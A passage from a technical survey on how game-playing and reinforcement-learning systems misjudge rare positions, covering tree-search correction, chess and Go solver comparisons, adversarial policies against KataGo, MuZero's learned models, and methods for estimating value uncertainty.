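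$$\frac{95 \times 0.99 + 5 \times (-1)}{100} = 0.89$$

A safe alternative worth 0.5 looks much worse, so the program plays the losing move even though its search has already found the refutation.

More visits will correct this error. On the opponent's turn, the refutation now scores almost 2 points higher than the other replies, so nearly all further visits go there. After 32 visits to the refutation, the losing move's average falls below 0.5 and the search turns to the safe move, which still has to overtake the losing move in visits. The correction takes longer if the search finds the refutation late. If the first 95,000 visits return 0.99, it takes about 31,000 visits at −1 to bring the average below 0.5.

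The search could avoid this delay by using the value of the opponent's best reply instead of an average. But it would then pick out the network's largest single error among thousands of positions, the same bias that taking the maximum causes in Q-learning. Averaging cancels independent errors, but not an error that all the positions in a branch share.

A refutation that the search never visits has no effect on the average. If all the replies look equally good and the policy gives the refutation a probability of 0.001, the search first tries it after roughly 1,000 visits to that position. KataGo gives unvisited moves a lower starting value, which can delay that first try much longer. With $c = 1$ and a deduction of 0.2, the bonus of $0.001\sqrt{N}$ offsets the deduction only after 40,000 visits.

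Refutations that take several unexpected moves are even harder to find. Suppose the opponent needs three such replies, the policy gives each a probability of 0.01, and the value estimates don't reflect the danger until the last one. The search then spends about 1% of its visits on the right reply at each turn, so it first reaches the end of the line after about a million visits. The policy learns from the same games as the value output, so a line that rarely occurred in training may well have both a wrong value and a low probability.

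*Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. The winning line starts with a check that had a policy probability of 7.4%, while a capture had 15.8%. The capture received 92.5% of the search and the check 7.4%, so the program searched more than four million positions after the check without finding the winning continuation.

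### Chess endgames

In most chess endgames with few pieces, a small search is enough to correct a network's mistakes. Researchers have solved every position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in databases called tablebases. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with the tablebases for three and four pieces. They tested every distinct position where a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

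The experiment used a strong network and a weak one trained for only 60 updates from a random start. The table adds up the mistakes over six types of four-piece endgame, covering about 20.6 million positions.

| Search | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy's first choice) | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 simulations per move | 171,936 | 714 |

Search cut the number of mistakes by a factor of 12 with the weak network and 67 with the strong one. It makes sense that search helped the strong network more, because it relies on the same network at almost every step. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with 400 simulations made no mistakes.

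The remaining mistakes were more frequent in rarer types of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. Without search, the strong network made a mistake in 2% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. With 400 simulations, the rates fell to 0.03% and 0.0014%. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found that the network made more errors in the smaller groups. Both comparisons measure rarity by counting positions in the tablebase, but the network may have seen these types of position in quite different proportions during training.

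Individual positions show how much search depends on the value output. In one example, a queen move wins and another only draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, but the network's value estimate was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so a few simulations were enough to correct the choice.

In another position, advancing a pawn wins and a king move draws. The policy's first choice was the pawn move, so the program would have played the winning move without search. But the network valued the king move at 0.146 and the pawn move at 0.105, and the search switched to the king move. The pawn move's average value rose sharply only after about 2,200 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and the program played it from 2,700 onwards. In a third position, the policy and the value estimates both favoured the wrong move,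 and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it. Search eventually found the right move in all three positions, but a program limited to 1,600 simulations would have played the wrong move in the last two.

### Go puzzles with exact answers

More search doesn't always help. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 Go endgame puzzles from a book. White can win each by half a point, and an exact solver can find the winning moves by breaking the board into independent areas. With a strong network, KataGo found a winning move in 58.2% of the puzzles without search and 73.6% with 100 visits.

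They then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. With a weak network, the success rate rose steadily to about 60%. With the strong network, it rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, almost all the visits after 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later changed to a losing one. KataGo's estimates for winning and losing moves were too close for the search to distinguish them, so extra visits only made it switch from one poor guess to another.

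Husna and Müller also played matches between KataGo and the solver, using easier positions from which KataGo could force a win. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the matches in one set and in every match in the other.

Search did better on Go problems where the goal is to save a group of stones from capture. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, combined Monte Carlo tree search with a method for proving that a group is safe. Their solver ignores moves in parts of the board that can't affect the proof and can reuse a proven local pattern wherever that pattern recurs.

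In one problem, White has to sacrifice three stones and later recapture in the space they leave behind. After the correct first move, the network's value for Black was 0.99, although Black's position was lost. Further search brought the value down to −0.95. The basic solver examined 251,137 positions to solve the problem, while the version that reused patterns examined 22,992. In a similar problem, the network's value after one move was 0.99 for White, although Black could win, and search again reached the right answer.

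Shih and colleagues suggest that such sacrifices may be too rare in the training data. This is a guess, and their network was small. They also chose their seven examples from the 83 of 106 problems that both solvers had solved, so the examples could not include an error that search failed to correct. Still, the examples show that search can correct a value that is almost as wrong as possible, if it can reach a proof.

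### The attack on KataGo

All of these tests used positions that people had chosen or listed in advance. Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a second program, the adversary, to find positions where KataGo would make mistakes.

The adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. It used Monte Carlo tree search, but on KataGo's turns in the search it chose moves from KataGo's policy output instead of its own. This let the adversary learn which moves KataGo tends to overlook. The method requires running KataGo's network but not reading its weights. As the adversary improved, its opponents changed from early, weak versions of KataGo to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

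The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game while the scoring rules still counted the adversary's stray stones against KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86.

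A very small search defeats this attack. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15.3% of its games to the same adversary, and with 32 or more it lost none. A stronger form of the attack, in which the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, won 88% of games against eight visits but only 8% against 16. A small search is probably enough because a single move refutes KataGo's mistaken pass. When the search tries a pass by KataGo followed by a pass by the adversary, the game is over, so the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

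Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Search helped much less against this attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human player at more than 128 visits per move. These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

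| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures each come from only 50 games, so their margin of error is more than ten percentage points. They also understate how well KataGo could play with that many visits, because it ran up to 1,024 searches in parallel to finish in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, KataGo lost most of its games even with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

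A separate test measured how much search KataGo needed to correct the error. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper chose ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits per move, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits, KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of them. With 50,000 it did so in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

The final adversary had also trained against KataGo with more search, and its traps took more moves to play out. In 25 sampled games that an earlier adversary won against KataGo with little search, the fastest capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits. A deeper search therefore finds more refutations, but an opponent can respond by choosing positions where the refutation is more moves away.

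The adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. One author learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server.

The most important result for rare positions is how long the weakness stayed hidden. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before, although KataGo had trained on about 57 million self-play games and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019. The capture was evidently rare in ordinary use, so it did little damage to KataGo's average results, but the adversary brought it about in game after game. A tester who weighted each position by its frequency in normal play would have given this error almost no weight and badly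 misjudged how KataGo would do against this opponent.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Programs can also make mistakes when no opponent is looking for them. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

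They tested each program on moves from 60 games it played against itself, spread over three training runs, and on positions reached by random legal moves. They also trained a second version with an extra training signal favouring the solver's best moves, but left its search and value targets unchanged.

| Game | Plain version, own games | Plain version, random positions | Solver-trained, own games | Solver-trained, random positions |
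|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 100% | 82.9% |

The plain Connect Four program matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (79%) in its own games, but on only 33 of 56 random positions (59%). We would expect such a drop if the program is weaker in positions it rarely reaches. But with only 56 positions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and random positions may have fewer good moves or be harder for some other reason.

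Rare positions can't explain all the mistakes either. The first mistake usually came within the first two moves, and every game starts from the same position. Training was also modest, at 20 rounds of 700 games, compared with 57 million games for KataGo. Kong and colleagues tested only the final version from each training run.

These percentages measure whether programs chose correct moves, not how accurate their values were. A program can choose the best move with inaccurate values if it still ranks the moves correctly, and it can miss the best move even when its values are nearly right. The Connect Four solver scores faster wins higher, so a winning move can count as a miss if a faster win was available. In the endgame study by Haque and colleagues, any move that kept the win counted as correct.

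AlphaZero trains its value output on the final results of games. In the plain Connect Four program's own games, the player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14%) because the other side failed to exploit its advantage. Each of those 117 positions gets a training target of 1, although its true value is −1. The program's mistakes thus produce wrong value targets, which can lead to further mistakes. In the plain Chomp programs, the player to move went on to win from only 3% to 4% of lost positions.

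In its own games, the solver-trained program for the larger Chomp board matched the solver on all 793 moves where a best move was defined, but it matched it on only 29 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the program had become unreliable in positions that perfect play may never reach. The program for the smaller board got every random position right but made a few mistakes in its own games. The samples are too small to show which result is typical.

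### Rarity and other causes

In these solver comparisons, the researchers did not count how often each tested position had occurred in training. The best direct evidence on frequency is still Neumann and Gros's measurement, in which value errors in Connect Four tended to rise gradually as positions became rarer. The other studies can only help rule out competing explanations.

The passing attack is strong evidence that KataGo's network is able to represent the right values. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's (6 blocks of layers instead of 40), but it had trained on games that ended this way. Its predictions of the final score were typically within about 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 200. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because these games were so different from those it had played against itself.

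The ring attack might work because KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network might not reliably detect that a chain of stones closes into a ring. However, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a summary by the same research group, reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, was also vulnerable. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the weakness. Both networks learned from self-play, so they may have lacked the same training examples.

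When Wang and colleagues changed a single stone to break the ring, a few units in one of the later layers of KataGo's network changed strongly. Further training on ring positions, one of the defences KataGo's developers tried, changed the same units. So the network may detect the ring but have learned the wrong value for it.

Some patterns are hard to learn even when they are common. *Impartial Games* (2022) argues that AlphaZero-style programs have trouble when the best move depends on parity, meaning whether some number is odd or even. A single change anywhere on the board can reverse the right answer, so nearly identical positions can have opposite values. The paper gives chess positions in which Leela struggles to find the winning move for this reason.

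Chomp allows a cleaner comparison because boards of similar size differ in whether a simple winning rule is known. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In sample games on two square boards, the plain program found the best move on every winning turn. The same training method did badly on the rectangular boards, for which no such rule is known. Since the boards differ little in size, the simpler pattern is the likely reason the program played better on square ones.

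The network had enough capacity for the rectangular boards, since the same type of network did far better when its training included the solver's moves. Giving the plain program the three most recent positions instead of one did not help. Kong and colleagues conclude that self-play may provide too weak a training signal, but they did not test this by varying the network or the amount of search.

Rarity and difficulty probably add to each other. A network can learn a simple pattern from a few examples and a difficult one from many, but it is likely to get a difficult pattern wrong if it has hardly any examples. Husna and Müller's puzzles may combine the two, since they come from a specialist book and are decided by half a point. Husna and Müller report that KataGo had not learned the relative values of moves in long corridors on the board, and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly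 less.

Where a network has few examples, its values may also depend partly on chance in training, so they can be right in one version and wrong in the next. Adversaries trained against one version of KataGo often did much worse against another. The ring adversary, for example, also beat an older network from partway through KataGo's training but had little success against a very early one. If the ring were simply difficult to evaluate, weaker networks should be at least as vulnerable.

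### When the model is learned too

The programs discussed so far search with the exact rules of the game. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of what follows each action and searches within that model. This makes it usable where nobody can write down the rules, but without exact rules the search loses its only source of certain information, and the network has to predict even the end of a game.

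*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) finds that MuZero's internal states become less accurate as the search looks further ahead. Averaging the values along a path reduces the effect, and the paper argues that planning can still work if the errors are random and average out to zero. The errors plausibly do average out in ordinary positions, but they would not in a branch where the network overestimates every position, as KataGo did with the ring.

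The training method can also introduce value errors. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero's training objective is not guaranteed to produce the correct value function, even if the model predicts every probability perfectly. The error arises when the model predicts one possible next state and the environment produces another. Training then pulls the value of the first towards the value of the second, even though the two states share only a predecessor.

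This matters most for rare outcomes. In the two-road example, suppose an ordinary trip leads to a state worth 10 and a jam is worth −10. When the model predicts a jam, the real trip is ordinary 999 times out of 1,000, so training pulls the jam's value towards 10. If this were the only training signal, both states' values would settle at the average outcome, $0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 10 = 9.98$, which is 0.02 too low for the ordinary state and 19.98 too high for the jam. MuZero also trains on the states that actually occur, which pulls the jam's value back towards −10, but jams seldom occur.

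A planner then acts on these errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, warns that a learned model can make search "confidently wrong", because the search may keep returning to branches that look good in the model but are dangerous in reality. It describes the risk as greater when the planner learns from a fixed dataset with poor coverage. The warning is based on how the method works, and the book doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. When search uses the exact rules, extra visits can eventually reach a finished game and correct the average, but with a learned model they may only repeat the same mistake.

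## Whether a system can tell that its estimate is unreliable

In the ring positions, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence. That number is a forecast of the game's result, not a measure of how many similar positions the network trained on. A network can output 0.99 because thousands of similar games ended in wins, or because it has generalised from games that only look similar.

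Researchers call randomness in outcomes aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance from missing data epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second, oddly shaped coin. The best estimate of the chance of heads may be 0.5 for both, but more tosses will barely change the first estimate and could move the second almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A system can't distinguish these cases from a single value estimate, so it needs another signal to detect ignorance.

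### Calibration on average and on rare positions

A network is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 99% of the positions to which it gives a 99% chance of winning should end in wins.

Suppose a network evaluates a million positions and gives 100,000 of them a 99% chance of winning. The player to move wins 99,000 of these, so the 99% estimates are perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the 100,000 positions contain an unfamiliar trap, and the player loses every one. A calibration check groups positions by predicted probability, so it counts those 100 losses among the 1,000 expected at 99% and doesn't reveal the problem. If a tester closely examines 1,000 positions chosen at random from the million, there is a 90% chance that none contains the trap.

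Like the average squared error, calibration depends on which positions occur. If an opponent steers the player into the trap in half of the games with a predicted 99% chance of winning, the player wins only about half of all games with that prediction. To find the error in advance, a tester would have to group positions by something other than predicted value, such as how familiar they are.

### Visit counts and novelty

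The simplest measure of familiarity is the number of visits. If returns from a state have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ returns has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This formula fails for rare outcomes if $\sigma$ is estimated from the same returns. After 100 trips that all earned 10, the measured $\sigma$ and the standard error are both 0, even though jams sometimes occur on the road.

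In large problems the exact same state seldom occurs twice, so researchers use a pseudo-count. They train a separate model to estimate how common each state is. Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for a state, and $\rho'$ its probability after one more training example of that state. With real counts of $N$ visits out of $n$, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

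If one more example raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10.

Random network distillation gives a similar score without modelling probabilities. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is usually accurate on states like those in the training data and inaccurate elsewhere, so the copying error measures novelty.

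A state can be novel without its value estimate being wrong, though. In Rawat's simulation, the wind-farm operator practically never encountered the same state twice, but the network still earned almost as much as dynamic programming. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a density model measures how similar states are without taking the task into account. They show that its novelty score can be a poor guide to uncertainty about the best action, even when rewards are a simple linear function.

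Familiar states can also have unreliable values, since a driver who has waited in 500 jams may never have pushed on in one. Counting state-action pairs fixes this, but only locally. The short road may have 10,000 visits while the value of a plan that uses it depends on an untried action one step later. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call such local signals "myopic". One remedy is to add up the uncertainty along the path ahead:

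$$u(s,a) = \eta(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $\eta$ is the local uncertainty, which can come from counts, and $u$ is an upper limit on the variance of the value estimate. Suppose the standard deviation for pushing on is 5,000, a variance of 25 million. The formula multiplies this variance by the 0.001 chance of a jam, which gives the start of the trip a variance of 25,000, or a standard deviation of 158. If the chance of a jam is known exactly, the correct standard deviation is $0.001 \times 5{,}000 = 5$. The limit is valid, but it becomes looser as the outcome becomes rarer.

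### Ensembles that agree on the same mistake

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their average and variance for an action are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,a), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu\bigr)^2$$

A large spread in an ensemble's estimates suggests that the data do not determine the value. Unlike a single network, an ensemble can distinguish ignorance of the value from randomness in the outcome. If ten networks all estimate a 50% chance of winning from a position, this suggests that the outcome is uncertain. If five estimate 0% and five estimate 100%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that the networks have not learned the position's value reliably.

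Statistical bootstrapping increases the disagreement between networks by giving each one different data. (In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" also means updating one estimate from another, which is unrelated.) Osband and colleagues include each transition in a given network's memory with probability 0.5, so estimates that depend on a few transitions vary between networks. But *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that bootstrapping can only resample what the agent has observed. The networks may still differ on untried actions because of their starting weights, which *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) describes as a form of prior.

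That difference can be tiny. Suppose five networks have all generalised from overtaking lorries and value pushing on at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The standard deviation is 0.14, but the average is 5,005 too high. The general relationship is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(Q_i - Q^\pi\bigr)^2 = \sigma^2 + \bigl(\mu - Q^\pi\bigr)^2$$

In the jam, the ensemble's variance is 0.02 and the squared error of its average is about 25 million, but the ensemble measures only the variance. By this identity, the variance equals the members' average squared error only if the ensemble's average is correct, which is what a tester wants to find out. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) nevertheless argues that ensemble variance exactly measures the squared prediction error and so certifies that a state is unlike the training data.

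Zanger and colleagues derive a formula for the spread in estimates after training among extremely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. The spread depends on the network design and on the states and actions in the data, but not on the rewards. It can therefore reflect how far an action is from the data, but not how bad the action is. For example, pushing on would have the same spread if its true value were 4.

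Osband and colleagues try to preserve disagreement by adding a fixed random function to each network:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

The prior $p_k$ never changes, and training adjusts only $f_k$ so that the sum of the two fits the data. The networks give similar estimates where there are many examples, because each $f_k$ cancels its own prior there, but their estimates differ elsewhere because the priors remain. The priors help most when the data contain no rewards, because networks without them may all learn to predict zero everywhere.

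The designer still has to choose $\beta$, and nothing in the driver's data shows that a mistake could cost 5,000. Shared architecture can also weaken the method. If a prior gives jams and lorries similar values, the training that cancels it for lorries probably cancels much of it for jams too. The 2026 Dirichlet-process paper instead adds samples from an assumed distribution to the real data so that unvisited regions keep some uncertainty, but the designer has to choose that distribution as well.

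### Distributions of returns

A distributional value function predicts the probability of each possible return instead of the average return. For the short road with waiting, a good one would predict a return of 10 with probability 0.999 and −10 with probability 0.001. This helps a driver who wants to avoid even unlikely bad outcomes.

The width of the range that a distributional value function predicts reflects randomness in the results, not how much data the network has. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. As the tosses accumulate, a distribution over the coin's probability of heads narrows around 0.5, while the output of a distributional value function settles on two equal peaks, at 0 and 1, because those are the results that occur. For pushing on, a distributional network could put nearly all its probability close to +5, and this narrow range would be as wrong as the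 single estimate.

### Acting on a lower estimate

A planner can account for uncertainty by ranking actions by a lower estimate, $\mu - k\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the networks' estimates. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) uses $k = 1$. If the estimates for pushing on have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 20, the lower estimate is −15, which is worse than the −10 for waiting, so the driver waits. But if the standard deviation is 0.14, the lower estimate is 4.86 and the driver still pushes on, and would do so unless $k$ exceeded about 106. Unlike the bounds in Bounded RTDP, this lower estimate is reliable only if the networks disagree more where their average is less accurate.

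Many methods train every network in an ensemble on the same pessimistic target, computed from the lower estimate at the next state. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that this can make the final estimates optimistic. Because the networks generalise, a penalty at one state also changes the values of other states. If lowering one state's value tends to raise another's, a penalty on the first becomes a bonus for the second. Such a bonus appeared in 221 of their 1,000 simulations of small random problems with linear models.

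If each network instead learns from its own target, the lower estimate can't exceed the ensemble's average, although it can still exceed the true value. On difficult maze tasks with a fixed dataset, this method beat the best previous methods by a wide margin. Ensembles designed to use less computation did not match separate networks on the harder tasks.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of unrecorded actions without estimating ignorance. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

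$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Bigl[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_D)\Bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $a_D$ is the action recorded in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action has a much higher estimated value than the recorded one. In the jam, the estimated value is −10 for waiting and +5 for pushing on, so the penalty is about 15. Training then lowers the value of pushing on, even though the data contain no accident.

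This method suits the driver's problem better than ensemble spread because it works even when every network would make the same mistake. But it applies only to states in the dataset and weights them by how often they occur, so training may leave a network's error in the jam uncorrected if that improves the fit elsewhere.

The similar penalty that Gulcehre and colleagues use stops once the recorded action is ahead by a fixed margin. They warn that applying it equally to all data would favour common actions over rare ones, even when the common ones are worse. So they multiply it by a weight that grows with success,

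$$w(s) = e^{(\hat{V}(s)-\bar{V})/0.5}$$

where $\hat{V}(s)$ is the recorded return from the state and $\bar{V}$ is the average. This is sensible for learning from successful play, but with the driver's unscaled rewards it removes the protection in the jam. A driver who waits there gets −10, compared with an average of about 10, so the weight is about $e^{-40}$.

Pessimism can also make the agent avoid good but unfamiliar states. Suppose a new bypass is worth 12, and the ensemble's estimates have an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 5. The lower estimate, one standard deviation below the average, is 7, so the driver prefers the long road, worth 8, and never takes the trips that would narrow the spread. In an emergency, every available action may be unfamiliar. With a strong penalty, the agent then ranks the actions mainly by how much data it has on each, which may have little to do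 with which one is best.

### Tests of the warning signals

Zanger and colleagues tested several of these signals on a dataset with deliberate gaps. The agent moved through a grid with four coloured doors and had to open one of a given colour. The policy that collected the data was expert in most situations but always failed in some, such as when the door was on the north wall. Before each run, the agent could reject a fixed number of colours. It rejected the ones whose values were most uncertain, then had to open a door of one of the remaining colours.

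They also introduced a signal of their own, called UVU, which invents a problem with a known answer. It treats a fixed random network $g$ as a value function and works out the rewards that would make it correct:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')$$

A second network then learns values for these rewards from the recorded transitions. It should recover $g$ where the data determine the values. Elsewhere, it can have zero temporal-difference error and still be far from $g$, so the squared difference between its values and $g$ is used as the warning signal. The table gives average returns, so higher is better.

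| How the agent rejected colours | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 with priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Novelty alone did worse than random choice. Most combinations of door and grid were in the data, so novelty could not identify the ones where the recorded behaviour was poor. The larger ensembles and UVU did much better, which is good evidence that value uncertainty can reveal a systematic gap, but weaker evidence about isolated rare states, because a failure on every north-wall door is a broad pattern. In the limit of infinite width, UVU's average squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, so UVU probably needs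 less compute than an ensemble but misses the same errors. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar invented rewards to guide exploration, and argues that when random functions are fitted in the ordinary way, the uncertainty estimate is likely to shrink too quickly.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested whether detectors could identify unusual conditions in a simulated lunar landing. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of a trained DQN agent, then introduced nine types of fault, with 20 runs of each. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a faulty step gets a higher warning score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

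Ensemble disagreement had an average detection score of 0.720, while the best detector, which compared the actual next state with an ensemble's predictions, averaged 0.874. Several detectors were almost perfect on noisy sensors, but the best score was 0.636 when the fault changed the lander's motion only while the main engine was firing. These ensembles predicted the next state rather than its value, so the test measures how well they detect faults, not errors in value estimates.

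Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Among the million positions with 100 traps, a detector that flags 90% of the traps and 5% of the other positions would raise 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Mittag and colleagues used equal numbers of faulty and normal steps, which makes detectors easier to compare but hides how many false alarms they raise when faults are rare.

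### Carrying uncertainty through tree search

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search discards any uncertainty in its value estimates. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) stores a variance with each new position and carries it back along the path with the value. For each move, it averages the standard deviations from all visits and does not shrink the result as visits increase. If the errors from 100 visits were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of 0.03. But the same network evaluated all 100 positions, so the errors may be shared, and the search keeps 0.3.

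The search then adds a multiple of this uncertainty to each move's value. A positive multiple favours exploration, and a negative one favours caution. Suppose a move that is actually a trap has an estimated value of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a safe move has a value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With a multiple of −2, the trap scores 0.39 and the safe move scores 0.40, so the search picks the safe move. But if the network's standard deviation for the trap is only 0.01, the trap scores 0.97 and the search picks it.

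Oren and colleagues tested only exploration and proposed the cautious version for later work. In one task, where a reward lies at the end of a single correct path through a grid, standard AlphaZero solved almost none of the grids. Their search solved the grids with much less experience than an agent that used uncertainty to choose its actions but not within the search.

On a programming task, counting programs by their effect on an example input led to a solution much sooner than counting every detail of the program's state. The results are good evidence that such counts can direct an agent to unvisited states, but they don't measure whether the counts identify wrong values.

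*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method scores each partial solution several times, randomly switching off parts of the scoring network each time (dropout), and uses the spread of the scores to decide where to search further. Osband and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, this spread stays the same if every training example is duplicated many times, so a large spread doesn't necessarily mean that examples were scarce.

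*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate confidence output and reports 30% fewer endgame blunders. The paper does not test this output on rare positions. The output was trained on professional games and games generated with KataGo, and those games may lack the same traps. None of these recent tests ranked states by how often they appeared in training and compared the warning signal with the true value error, though solved board games would allow it.

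### High-confidence bounds from simulation

If a simulator can start from any state, a tester can measure value error without relying on the network's own signals. Sajed and colleagues use the usual comparison with simulated returns to compute a bound on the average error that holds with a specified probability. They draw $m$ states from a chosen distribution $d$ and simulate runs from each one until a confidence interval around its average return is narrow enough.

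The number of states depends on the cap $c$ on the percentage error, the number of comparisons $K$, the allowed probability of failure $\delta$, and the error $\epsilon_m$ allowed from sampling states:

$$m = \frac{c^2 \ln(4K/\delta)}{2\epsilon_m^2}$$

For one comparison with a cap of 200%, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.05$, the tester needs 2,951 states. Cutting $\epsilon_m$ to 0.005 raises this to about 295,000. Adding comparisons has a smaller effect, as 1,000 comparisons with $\epsilon_m = 0.05$ need about 8,500 states.

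The runs take much more computation. Sajed and colleagues tested 100 states in each of two small benchmark problems. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill, each state needed roughly 1,000 runs for 5% accuracy and 10,000 for 1%. In Puddle World, where large penalties vary a lot between runs, each state needed roughly 100,000 runs for 5% accuracy and a million for 1%. Checking 2,951 Puddle World states at 5% accuracy would therefore take about 300 million runs. The procedure typically used 10 to 100 times as many runs as an ideal method would need.

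Part of the reason is that the confidence interval allows for rare outcomes that haven't occurred yet. After $j$ runs, its half-width is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2x}{j}} + \frac{3V_{\max}x}{j}$$

where $\sigma$ is the measured standard deviation, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a value, and $x$ depends on the required confidence. Suppose a driver who pushes on in jams has made 10,000 simulated trips on the short road without meeting one. The measured $\sigma$ is 0, but with $V_{\max} = 5{,}000$ and 90% confidence, $x$ is about 12 and the interval is still ±18. That is far too wide to show that the short road is better than the long one. The protection comes from the designer's knowledge that a loss of 5,000 is possible, which a count or an ensemble doesn't have.

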